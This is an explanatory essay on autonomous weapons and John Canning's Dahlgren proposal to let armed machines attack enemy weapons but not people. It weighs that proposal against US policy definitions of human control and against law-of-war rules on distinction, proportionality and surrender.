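# Autonomous Attack on Hostile Weapons: The Arguments and the Claim of a New Kind of Warfare

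## What it means for a weapon to engage a target on its own

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Selecting means picking out a particular target, and engaging means using force against it. The US Navy has had such a weapon at sea since 1980, a radar-guided gun called Phalanx that can shoot at an incoming missile seconds before it would hit the ship.

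Some engineers and officers would extend the same permission much further, letting an armed machine attack enemy weapons without a person approving each shot, provided that it never selects people as targets. John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren, Virginia, gave this idea its best-known form and called it a new paradigm of warfare, in which an enemy loses his weapons rather than his life. The idea and the objections to it both depend on a few terms that are easily confused. The Phalanx gun helps to distinguish them because it can carry out a whole attack by itself. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets unaided, then performs "kill assessment", a check on whether the shots worked.

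### One engagement, step by step

Military writers divide an attack into a series of steps called the "kill chain". The number of steps varies by writer, but this section uses six: detect, track, identify, decide, fire, and assess. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Chapter 1 Introduction*, an undated course text for naval officers, the student plays the officer on watch aboard a cruiser off the coast of a hostile country. That officer's engagement and the gun's go through the same six steps, but people are involved at different ones.

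On the cruiser, detection begins when a receiver picks up a radar signal and matches it against stored records of known radars. The ship's own radar then finds a faint echo on the same bearing. Phalanx has its own radar and, in the current version, an electro-optical sensor. Any radar must separate the target's echo from clutter caused by rain, the earth's surface, enemy jamming and the set's own circuitry.

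Tracking means measuring the target's position repeatedly until its course and speed are clear. A computer can then predict where the target will be when the shot arrives. Motors turn the sensor and the launcher or gun, while a feedback loop measures and reduces the gap between where the sensor points and where the target is. Some error always remains, so "on target" means that the error is small enough.

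The two engagements differ at the identification step. The cruiser's equipment classifies the signal as belonging to an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. The aircraft's radar then switches from searching to following a single target, which suggests an imminent launch, and the officer concludes under the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is permissible) that the pilot has hostile intent. An autonomous weapon has only sensor data and target characteristics that somebody defined beforehand, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. Any judgement about hostility was therefore made earlier, by whoever set the rule for which measurements count as a threat.

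On the cruiser, the officer decides whether to attack. He chooses a missile, waits for the report that the system has locked on, and authorises the launch. When Phalanx works by itself, a condition in its software replaces that decision, and the gun fires if the track meets the criteria.

It fires 20-millimetre rounds at 4,500 a minute against missiles and aircraft. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about twenty seconds of continuous fire. The sensors then assess whether the target is still flying. On the cruiser, the radar follows the aircraft down into the sea.

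### Where the person stands

A person could be involved in any of the six steps, but US policy focuses almost entirely on one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, prioritize them, decide when to fire and guide itself to the selected target. It still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which target to attack.

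People also describe these differences in terms of a decision-making "loop." The table below matches the two sets of terms as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) does. The last column shows how the ship's gun might work under each arrangement and does not describe any navy's actual drill.

| Arrangement | Common name | What the person does | The ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
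| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target | Tracks the missile, then waits for a sailor's approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches and can stop the attack | Fires by itself unless a sailor breaks off |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then takes no further part | Fires with nobody watching |

The middle row causes much confusion. The directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous because it needs no input after activation, but other writers reserve "autonomous", or "fully autonomous", for the bottom row. An admiral who says that a sailor supervises a gun and a critic who calls the same gun autonomous can therefore both be right.

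Supervision also helps more in some engagements than in others. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Dahlgren centre, describes guns like Phalanx as a last line of defence when a threat is seconds from impact, with automated responses faster than human reaction. A sailor supervising such a gun can switch it off after a mistake to prevent another, but has much less chance of preventing the first.

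The same hardware can also belong in different rows. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. The official definitions differ slightly in what they test, because an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its makers or users *intend* for targets a person has selected. A drone like Altius could meet both descriptions. For approval, the directive treats a weapon that has both modes as autonomous.

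Even in the bottom row, someone chose to switch the weapon on, in this place and against this class of target. US policy requires every such system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. A captain who activates the gun in open water during an attack has already exercised a lot of judgement, but he doesn't know exactly which object it will shoot or when.

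### The definition and its edges

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, rightly calls this a functional definition rather than a physical one. It doesn't mention a robot body or artificial intelligence, and it doesn't require the weapon to be uncrewed. Phalanx, for example, is mounted on a crewed ship.

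Remote control differs from autonomy because an operator actively controls the platform from somewhere else. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires from a console hundreds of miles away is not an autonomous weapon, even though nobody is aboard.

Homing missiles come closer to engaging targets on their own. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, and some versions find their target only once they are in flight. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. For missiles that lock on after launch, this depends on crews launching so that, as far as possible, the selected target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker turns on. If a crew launches carelessly into a crowded sea, the missile may lock on to a ship that nobody chose.

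Under the directive, an operator can also select a "specific target group" rather than a single object. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so an operator who sends a weapon to find tanks of that model has left the selection to the machine. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and destroys them, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by this test.

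The test is unclear in some cases. In an example from the same analysis, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking what a person selected. The directive sets no limit of time or distance that would settle the question.

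Outsiders also struggle to tell from a wreck or a video which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this as evidence of full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone also conflict. Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but calls the V2U fully autonomous in the next sentence. Claims that a weapon was autonomous in combat deserve caution until someone shows how its users had set it.

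States have not agreed on a common definition, so the US one has no special standing abroad. The directive also deliberately excludes some weapons, such as mines, even though a mine goes off without anyone's approval. CSIS argues that it should be widened to cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because such software may select the targets while the drone only delivers the explosive. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new text had become public by early December.

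### Four terms from the law of war

International humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on people and states, not on weapons. The captain who activates a gun can obey or break that law, and so can the officials who approved the gun.

A **military objective** is an object that forces may lawfully attack because it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A missile on its way to a warship clearly meets both conditions, but a civilian airliner on a similar course does not, nor does a wrecked radar that the enemy has abandoned. Whether an object qualifies thus depends on what it is doing at the time as well as on its type, which makes the question harder for a machine that matches stored characteristics.

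**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. To meet it, the captain needs good reason to think, given the traffic in the area, that the gun will fire at missiles and not at airliners.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Rounds that miss a missile hardly matter in mid-ocean, but in a harbour they could hit the town behind it, so the risk to civilians must be weighed even though the target is the same. The law also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians, and for an automatic gun most of these must be taken before activation.

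A person who has surrendered, been captured, or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness is **hors de combat** (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. A large part of the appeal of letting machines attack only things is that this rule does not apply to a missile, which cannot surrender, though it fully applies to the crew of a tank.

### Who selects, what the target is, and what the attack is for

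Arguments about autonomous weapons often treat three separate questions as one: whether the machine selects the target, whether the target is a thing or a person, and whether the use is defensive or offensive. When Phalanx shoots down a missile, the machine selects the target, the target is a thing, and the use is defensive. Any one of these can change without the others changing, so they should be considered separately.

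If Phalanx waits for a sailor's approval before firing, a person selects the target, though the target is still a missile and the purpose is still defence. Harpy selects its own targets, which are also material, but its purpose is attack because its users send it out to find radars. An imaginary gun on a camp's perimeter that fired at anyone who crossed a line would be defensive, like Phalanx, but would select people. A pilot who attacks soldiers with a remotely controlled drone also targets people, but without autonomy.

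The Department of Defense sets separate conditions for exempting certain ship and base defences from extra senior review. An operator must supervise the weapon, the target must be materiel (an object rather than a person), and the weapon must be used for local defence against urgent attacks or saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one.

Even the distinction between objects and people is not always clear. The U.S. Navy lists aircraft, helicopters and small fast boats among the threats that the current Phalanx can counter, and those usually have people in them. A materiel-only rule would let a machine acting alone select objects but never people. Under that rule, a boat would be the target and its crew would not, though the crew might still die. The rule also places no limit on purpose, so it would allow a machine to search for enemy weapons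 as well as wait for them, as a ship's gun does. A good record for ships' guns firing at missiles is therefore only partial evidence for this broader rule.

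## The Dahlgren proposal to let machines attack weapons but not people

The materiel-only rule began as an answer to a staffing problem. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 briefing, Canning complained that current practice effectively "welded" an operator to every armed unmanned machine, because someone had to control the release of weapons so that the machine did not accidentally kill a person. A navy can manage this with a few drones, but Canning called it a "performance- and cost-killer" for large numbers. He thought the machines would no longer each need an operator if they attacked only weapons.

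### The engineers' question and the lawyers' condition

Canning had already written about cost in a 2005 Dahlgren report, *A Definitive Work on Factors Impacting the Arming of Unmanned Vehicles*. Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, drew on it to point out that an armed drone puts an expensive machine between the soldier and his weapon. The soldier must still be paid, and people are typically the largest cost over a system's life. The 2005 report also described two conflicting American attitudes. The public expected few casualties on its own side, which favoured sending machines, but fear of machines going out of control made officials reluctant to arm them. Canning thought this reluctance had eased a little after armed Predator drones succeeded in Afghanistan and Yemen.

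By then Dahlgren had already consulted lawyers about arming unmanned systems, at a meeting it hosted on 23 September 2003. Canning (2009) writes in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that the engineers wanted to know what it would take to build fully autonomous machines that could "decide for themselves when to pull the trigger". They expected the law to be a major obstacle, so they invited the international lawyers of the Navy's Judge Advocate General (the head of its legal branch) and the general counsel's staff from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

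Canning says in NSWC Dahlgren Division's *DoD, Industry and University UxS Experts Convene at Navy Technical Exchange* (2017) that he had pursued the autonomous use of weapons since late 2002. The limit on what these weapons could attack came later, out of talks with the Navy's lawyers. According to Canning and Dabringer, the lawyers were going to insist on a person in the loop for any armed unmanned system designed to target people, to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and control the weapon. The talks left open the possibility that a machine designed to target only weapons could fire without that person.

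The makers' intention matters because the Pentagon reviews a new weapon for its intended use, not for everything somebody might do with it. Canning wrote that reviewers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, or suffering out of proportion to the military advantage, whether its users can direct it at lawful targets, and whether a treaty or a domestic law forbids it. The second question is easier to answer for a machine meant to attack tanks than for one meant to attack insurgents, who dress like the civilians around them.

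The account so far comes from Canning, the engineer behind the proposal. Trimble (2007), in *Robot Rules of War*, reported that legal representatives in the Office of the Secretary of Defense denied knowing of the proposal or having any interest in it. Both accounts could be true, since a lawyer can discuss an idea with an engineer without his office adopting it. But the lawyers' condition is known from Canning's report of conversations, which is weaker evidence than a published legal opinion. Trimble also wrote that the law of armed conflict itself requires an operator before an unmanned system can fire. The condition Canning reported is narrower, because it applied only to machines designed to target people.

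### Which targets the machine gives up

Canning started from what the law already permits. He sorted situations by whether the people are lawful targets and whether the things are, which gives four combinations. He filled in this grid twice, once for armed forces in general and once for a machine acting alone. The table below shows both grids side by side, with examples added here for illustration.

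| Lawful targets present | Example | What the law permits | What the machine may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and things | A tank and its crew | Target both | Target the things but not the people |
| Things only | A rocket launcher among villagers | Target the things | Target the things |
| People only | Soldiers eating in a café | Target the people | "Won't target" |
| Neither | A family eating in a café | "Can't target" | "Can't target" |

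The law would allow an attack on the soldiers in the café, but the machine's designers choose to rule it out. Canning quoted a US Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations a force could target the gun, the person holding it, or both, and that "legally there's no difference". Canning proposed the limit to avoid the hardest part of the reviewers' second question, which is telling a fighter from a bystander, and did not claim that disarming was legally preferable to killing.

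The grid covers only distinction. In the second row, the machine may target the rocket launcher, but proportionality still protects the villagers next to it. The grid gives no way to weigh their lives against the value of destroying the launcher, so whoever sends the machine has to do that beforehand.

### The bow, the arrow and the archer

Canning summarises the rule in terms of archery. A machine acting alone may attack the bow or the arrow but never the archer. The arrow is anything flying towards its target, such as a missile. The bow is the weapon that launches it, such as a rifle, tank or warship, and the archer is the person using that weapon.

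Arrows are the easy case because a missile has no crew. Bows usually have somebody next to them or inside them, so Canning and Dabringer ask whether the enemy is carrying his bow or riding it. If he is riding it, the attacker doesn't have to sink the ship and drown the crew. A "mobility kill" disables the engine or steering. A "mission kill" stops the vehicle from doing its job, for instance by putting a hole through a tank's main gun barrel.

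Canning and Dabringer consider a limited number of crew deaths acceptable as "collateral damage", because the crew are themselves lawful targets. The phrase is a little misleading, since the ban on excessive collateral harm protects civilians, and the deaths of tank crewmen would not count against the attack.

The proposal is much harder to apply to a weapon that somebody is carrying. In Trimble's example, the machine may destroy an insurgent's AK-47, and if the insurgent dies too, his death counts as collateral damage. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots*, also from April 2007, read the proposal the same way and joked about robots prying guns from cold dead hands. The 2006 briefing supports that reading, since Canning wrote there that people may still die "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war".

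Canning later described a gentler approach. In the chapter with Dabringer, which cites the 2009 article for it, his "dream machine" marches up to an enemy combatant, takes the rifle out of his hands, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, hands back the two pieces and tells him to have a nice day. Nobody dies in this version, but it would require a much more capable robot than shooting at the rifle would.

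### Warning, switching and recording

Canning wanted a machine looking for mortars, for example, to carry several kinds of sensor, including imaging radar, infrared and low-light cameras, because he expected no single one to be enough. Its software would combine the readings, recognise a mortar as a weapon and share what it learned about unfamiliar weapons with other machines.

Before firing, the machine would warn the mortar's crew that it was about to attack their weapon. It could also carry non-lethal equipment to drive the crew away. Canning suggested Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully. The machine would then destroy the mortar with a gun, a missile or a directed-energy weapon such as a laser. The crew could survive by leaving the mortar, but would die if they kept using it.

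This warning separates disarming people from shooting at what they are holding, but it takes time. Canning also wanted the machine to shoot faster and straighter than a human and to act before the enemy could react. He didn't explain how long the mortar crew would have to decide, or what would happen if they used the time to fire.

Canning's slogan for his proposal was to let machines target machines and "let men target men". Some attacks have to be on people, and his example was disabling an enemy's command structure. For these he proposed a switch called "Dial-a-Level", with which an operator would change the level of autonomy, take remote control and make the decision himself.

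The same machine could thus do both. A setting keeps it from attacking people by itself, and the force that owns the machine controls that setting. The operator's role isn't simple either. Canning and Dabringer discuss the work of Peter Asaro, who pointed out that the rules of war leave a lot to interpretation. He wanted engineers to study how operators actually reach moral decisions and to design the controls around that. He also suspected that operators may need to feel some of the stress of combat to judge well.

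One defence in the 2006 briefing fits badly with the rest of it. Canning expected the enemy to shoot at these machines, and one of the defences he listed was to "Kill the source" of the fire, since the shooter had already shown hostile intent. If the source is a sniper, the machine would be firing at the spot where a man is lying, and Canning did not add that an operator must approve the shot. A reader could take "source" to mean the rifle, but that raises the AK-47 problem again, this time without any warning.

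The last component is a recorder that would store the machine's sensor data from before and during each engagement. Canning worried that an enemy might "spoof" the machine, or trick its sensors, so that it killed somebody it shouldn't, and that political support for the war could then vanish almost at once. He compared the recorder to the video cameras in police cars and said it would supply "direct evidence of enemy guilt". He presented the recordings as a defence against enemy tricks, but they would also show the machine's own mistakes.

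### The five older weapons

Canning argued that American forces had been letting machines attack weapons for decades. Three of the five systems on his 2006 list defend against attack from the air: the Phalanx gun, the Army's Patriot missile system, and Aegis, the radar and missile system on many US warships. In its Auto-Special mode, Aegis handles an attack from first detection to checking whether the target is destroyed, and decides whether to fire again. Patriot can also run with no human intervention. Canning gave the example of a missile approaching at five times the speed of sound, or roughly a mile every second. If radar detects it 50 miles away, the defenders have less than a minute to respond.

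The other two attacked vessels with people aboard. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which Canning dates from 1983 to about 1992, flew most of the way to where its users expected the enemy ship to be. It then weaved back and forth, picking up the ship's radar emissions and using its own radar to lock on. CAPTOR, which Canning called a mousetrap that chases the mouse, was a mine in service from 1979 to 2000. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a homing torpedo when it heard a submarine.

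Canning described these systems as legal precedent, by which he meant accepted practice, not a court ruling. The Pentagon requires a legal review of every weapon it acquires, so he took these five as proof that automatic attack on bows and arrows is lawful. It is less clear how well each one supports his proposal. Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx attack incoming arrows, whereas Canning wanted machines that search a battlefield for bows. CAPTOR attacked a kind of bow, but only when one came past. Only the Tomahawk searched for its targets, and by his own dates both it and CAPTOR had left service before he gave the briefing. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy would have been a closer parallel, but all his examples are American.

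The Register pointed out that in the air-defence examples, a piloted jet may be hard to tell from a missile on radar, and it may be too late to shoot by the time a person has given permission.

Canning also used landmines to support the distinction between people and things, but his reasoning changed. In 2006 he noted that most of the world was abandoning anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines attracted much less debate. He said the essential problem was persistence, because anti-personnel mines stay lethal for decades after the armies have left. That doesn't show that the mines were objectionable because they targeted people. Canning and Dabringer later gave a reason that fits the conclusion better. They wrote that anti-personnel mines can't tell a soldier from a child, while anti-tank mines remain legal because they target things.

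### The argument in steps

Put in order and condensed, the proposal has six premises.

1. **Technical:** Large numbers of armed machines are effective and affordable only if they don't each need an operator.
2. **Legal:** Reviewers will insist on an operator for any machine designed to target people, because it can't reliably tell fighters from civilians.
3. **Legal:** The law allows attacks on enemy weapons, and the United States has already fielded systems that carry them out automatically.
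4. **Technical:** Machines can recognise weapons well enough to attack them and leave other things alone.
5. **Technical, and mostly unspoken:** Destroying weapons will defeat an enemy often enough that operators need to handle only a small number of attacks on people.
6. **Moral:** It is better to disarm an enemy than to kill him, and fair to leave him the choice between giving up his weapon and risking death.

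Canning concludes that the United States should build armed machines that attack weapons by themselves, and should leave attacks on people to human operators.

The first five premises imply that the machines would be useful and probably lawful, which would be enough for someone who cared nothing for the lives of enemy soldiers. With the sixth, the proposal would also improve the conduct of war, as well as require fewer staff.

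The proposal depends most on the fourth premise. If a machine can't tell a mortar from a length of drainpipe, the reviewers' question about lawful targets arises again, and the rule protects people near the drainpipe only in principle. On this premise, the 2006 briefing lists technologies to develop but gives no test results. Canning acknowledged this, naming sensors and artificial intelligence among the things that still needed work.

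### What Canning meant by a new paradigm

In 2006, Canning used the word "paradigm" for two different things. One was the existing requirement for an operator to control every release of weapons. The other was the practice of people aiming their weapons at their enemies, which he wrote had gone on since the beginning of human history. He argued that armed unmanned systems offered a chance to break with this practice if they were built to target an enemy's weapons "instead of the people who are employing them".

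Only the second sense of "paradigm shift" lasted. Canning and Dabringer use the term for the possibility of disarming an enemy instead of killing him. The shift is in what an attack is aimed at and meant to achieve, not in faster computers or robots replacing soldiers. A human gunner who shoots out a tank's engine and lets the crew walk away is already fighting in the new way. Robots matter because, as Canning and Dabringer put it, they have no life to lose, so a commander could send one to take away a man's rifle when he would never send a soldier to try it.

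Canning's reasons for wanting the change shifted over the years. The 2006 briefing is subtitled *The difference between "Winning the War" and "Winning the Peace"*, and much of its moral material concerns how killing affects the side that does it. Canning showed the ruins of Hiroshima and Dresden and argued that destruction beyond what the military objective requires can prolong a war and make a lasting peace harder to secure. He added that television coverage of the Vietnam War had contributed to unrest in the United States. His summary ended with the practical argument that, without the weapons-only rule, cost and performance would make widespread use of fully autonomous armed systems impossible.

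By 2010 the main claim was ethical. Canning and Dabringer acknowledged that they had turned to attacking weapons because of legal worries about telling targets apart, but they now called the result a fundamental improvement in the ethics of war. Canning opened a later Dahlgren workshop by explaining to fellow engineers why autonomous weapons were worth pursuing on moral grounds. The chapter carries a disclaimer that his views are not the Navy's.

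The alternatives he argued against also changed. In 2006 he compared his rule with having an operator for every machine. In 2010 he and Dabringer also responded to Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. This software module would apply the rules of engagement without anger or fear, and so might make more ethical decisions than a soldier. A robot with one could attack enemy combatants by itself while sparing civilians.

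Canning and Dabringer objected that a machine that targets people was unlikely to pass legal review, and that nobody could deliver something as complicated as an ethics module without bugs, or know when the last bug was gone. The second objection is a good one, but it also applies to Canning's own machine. Software that recognises weapons across a whole battlefield is complicated, and a bug in it could kill a civilian.

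## What counts as a hostile weapon

Canning's rule lets a machine acting alone attack the bow or the arrow, so somebody has to decide which objects count as either before the machine can be built. A missile heading towards a ship seems clearly to be a hostile weapon. The term is harder to apply to a tank parked in its depot, which isn't attacking anybody, or to a fishing boat packed with explosives, which may be part of an attack but wasn't built as a weapon.

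### Three meanings of "hostile"

An object can be hostile because it belongs to the enemy, because it is attacking, or because it is about to attack. The permitted use of force differs in each case.

In a war, military equipment is usually a target if it belongs to the enemy's armed forces. A force may bomb a parked tank without giving warning or waiting for it to move. The standing rules of engagement for US forces allow commanders to do this once a competent authority has declared the enemy force hostile. But enemy ownership alone doesn't make something a target, since an enemy state also owns schools and ambulances. The International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), the final report of a study group of lawyers, warns that treating everything the enemy owns as a military objective would clearly break the law.

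A hostile act is an attack that is already under way. Defenders may use force in self-defence against it, in peacetime as well as in war, even if the attackers belong to no army, but only as much force as they need and only while the threat lasts. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Coffin (2019), a US Navy lawyer, gives the example of a farmer who picks up a discarded weapon, fires two shots at soldiers, drops it and goes back to farming. The soldiers could shoot back while he was firing. Under the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, whether they may attack him afterwards depends on factors such as how much harm he did, why he did it and how closely his act was connected to the fighting.

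Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force. It allows a defender to shoot first, but the defender must infer what somebody is going to do. The cruiser officer in the naval course text made such an inference when an aircraft's radar switched from searching to following a single target. Coffin argues that working out a person's intent takes ethical judgement, which nobody should delegate to a machine.

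A missile seconds from a ship is hostile in all three senses, so an automatic gun can shoot it down without a choice between them. A machine that searches the countryside for mortars relies mainly on who owns the weapon, because a mortar may not have fired for days. Canning blurred the difference when he wrote that anyone firing at the machine had already established "hostile intent". In US terms, firing is a hostile act. It justifies shooting back at the farmer while he fires his two shots, but gives no general permission to hunt him down later.

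### Military by nature

The legal definition of a military objective comes from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. Under this definition, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Law Association considers the definition customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

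"Nature" means the object's intrinsic character. A military aircraft is a military objective even when it is parked in a hangar. The study group cites another expert group's list, which includes missiles and other weapons, warships, military vehicles except medical ones, and military aircraft with or without a crew. A civilian bridge, by contrast, becomes a military objective through its use when troops cross it.

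Coffin thinks programmers could put a list of military equipment into a machine, which could then attack those objects without making any ethical decision. He would also let the machine act on an object's present use where this is plainly factual, as with a civilian aeroplane carrying troops. He would have people make the judgements about location and future purpose and pass them to the machine.

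However, an object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some members of the International Law Association group thought that destroying military equipment might almost automatically do so, while others disagreed. The group also opposed sweeping classification in advance, because attackers have a continuing duty to check their targets. A target list stored in a machine classifies targets in advance. In one of Coffin's own examples, a minelaying ship is a more valuable target before it has laid its mines than afterwards, and more valuable 10 nautical miles from the fighting than 300, but the list would identify the same ship in every case.

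An object's nature can also change. The study group gives the example of a deserted barracks that now houses refugees. An old tank displayed as a war memorial would raise the same problem for a machine that recognises tanks by shape.

The machine needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, reports that a July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's manual introduced a presumption of civilian status and expanded its discussion of feasible precautions for verifying targets. An uncertain match should therefore stop an attack. Voss also found that the changes created confusion about how to implement them, which programmers would have to resolve before setting a match threshold.

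### From a missile to a rifle

The table below compares eight objects using the same questions, on the assumption that all of them belong to the enemy's armed forces and that a war is under way.

| Object | Military objective by nature? | Who is likely to die? | Could anyone aboard surrender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in flight | Yes | Nobody, unless debris falls on people | Nobody is aboard |
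| Uncrewed drone | Yes for a military model, but a shop-bought one only by use | Nobody aboard, perhaps someone underneath | Nobody is aboard |
| Uncrewed boat | Yes for a military model, but a converted pleasure boat only by use | Nobody, if it really is empty | Nobody is aboard |
| Emitting radar | Yes for a military set, but a civil one only by use | Operators in or near its cabin | The operators could, if the attacker could recognise it |
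| Unattended gun | Yes | Anyone sheltering nearby | Nobody is at the gun |
| Crewed tank or ship | Yes | A few people in a tank, sometimes hundreds on a ship | Yes, if the attacker could recognise it |
| Crewed aircraft | Yes | The crew and any passengers | Rarely in flight, though they may be able to bail out |
| Rifle in a soldier's hands | Yes for an army rifle | The soldier | Yes, by putting it down and raising his hands |

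For missiles, drones and uncrewed boats, the distinction between things and people works as Canning intended, because destroying the object spares everyone on the other side. Identifying the object is still hard. Soldiers fly small drones that hobbyists can also buy. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. An enemy's version would look much like a holidaymaker's jet ski, and whether anyone was riding it would matter a great deal.

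Radars are an intermediate case. A weapon like Harpy homes in on a radar's transmissions, which are good evidence that the radar is working at that moment, whereas a picture of a parked vehicle doesn't show whether the vehicle is in use. But the radar's operators may be sitting beside the antenna, and although switching it off might save them, doing so is not a surrender. If the radar also guides civilian flights, the attacker must consider how losing it would affect them. The International Law Association group applies this reasoning to a power station that supplies both a town and a military compound. The station may be a lawful target, but the foreseeable harm to civilians from losing electricity still counts against the attack.

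Attacks on crewed vehicles kill people even when the weapon works as planned. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes a US bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions called "skeets", each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to select an armoured vehicle. US forces used it in Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles, but this doesn't reduce the danger to the crews. The skeets strike within seconds of their release, so nobody inside a tank has time to surrender.

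Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, also describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a flying weapon much closer to Canning's proposal. Its developers wanted it to find mobile missile launchers that hid after firing. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially when it searched larger areas or for longer.

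Coffin considers naval warfare the best setting for autonomous attack, because warships have distinctive profiles and few civilians are likely to be aboard or nearby. The CAPTOR mine's setting was even easier because, as Work points out, there were no civilian objects around it underwater and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Both are good arguments about distinction. But hitting the right target may also kill the most people in these settings, because a warship can have hundreds of people aboard and a submarine's crew has little chance of escape.

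*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a weapon aimed only at objects may still be lethal, even by design, if its makers intend it to destroy crewed vehicles. It still argues that aiming at vehicles, ships and aircraft greatly simplifies the moral and legal questions. This does make targets easier to identify, since a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes, but it does much less to simplify questions about the crew's right to surrender.

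Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A tank crew can surrender by climbing out with their hands up, and a ship's crew can do so by stopping and lowering the flag. A machine that looks only for tanks can't distinguish a crew that is fighting from one that is surrendering. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, but those drones were remotely piloted by people watching the video.

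Attacks on aircraft show one advantage of a machine that targets only objects. Surrendering in flight is rarely practical, but the protocol forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. An angry gunner might shoot at a parachutist, but a machine that recognises only aircraft would not target one.

The distinction between things and people therefore matters most morally when nobody is in or beside the thing. Once there is a crew, calling the target "materiel" still helps with identification, but the crew may die just as if the attacker had aimed at them. Coffin instead distinguishes questions of fact from questions that need ethical judgement. He would let a machine attack uniformed soldiers as well as tanks, because he regards recognising a uniform as a question of fact. Supporters of the materiel-only rule who accept the deaths of tank crews need a reason to treat an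 infantryman differently. One reason is that soldiers on foot are more exposed and more often wounded or surrendering in plain view. Coffin replies that sensors might detect injuries better than a soldier can, and that a machine can wait because its own survival matters less.

### The rifle and the man holding it

The rifle is the hardest case for the rule. Burton, the Air Force lawyer whom Canning quoted, often saw no legal difference between targeting the gun and targeting its holder. The proportionality rule doesn't create one either. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes combatants as having much more limited protection from attack than civilians. According to the International Law Association, harm to people whom a force may lawfully attack does not count against the attack in the proportionality calculation. The loss of their fighting capacity may even count as part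 of the military advantage. So the rifleman's death, which Canning's scheme treats as a regrettable side effect, could legally count in the attack's favour.

The Register's 2007 joke about cold dead hands rested on a serious objection, that a robot could kill a man without anyone's approval by attacking his rifle. A soldier would have no legal complaint, since a person could have shot him anyway. But Canning had promised that an operator would approve attacks on people. If the software can list the target as a rifle, it no longer needs that approval, even though the attack would still kill the man.

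The law protects some people holding or lying beside rifles, such as a soldier so badly wounded that he is hors de combat (out of the fight). The treaty wording on proportionality mentions only civilians, but the International Law Association group agreed that excessive incidental harm to other protected people also makes an attack unlawful. The group noted that the Pentagon took the opposite view in the 2016 version of its manual. Under the Pentagon's view, the wounded soldier's death might not count in the proportionality calculation if the machine was aiming at his rifle.

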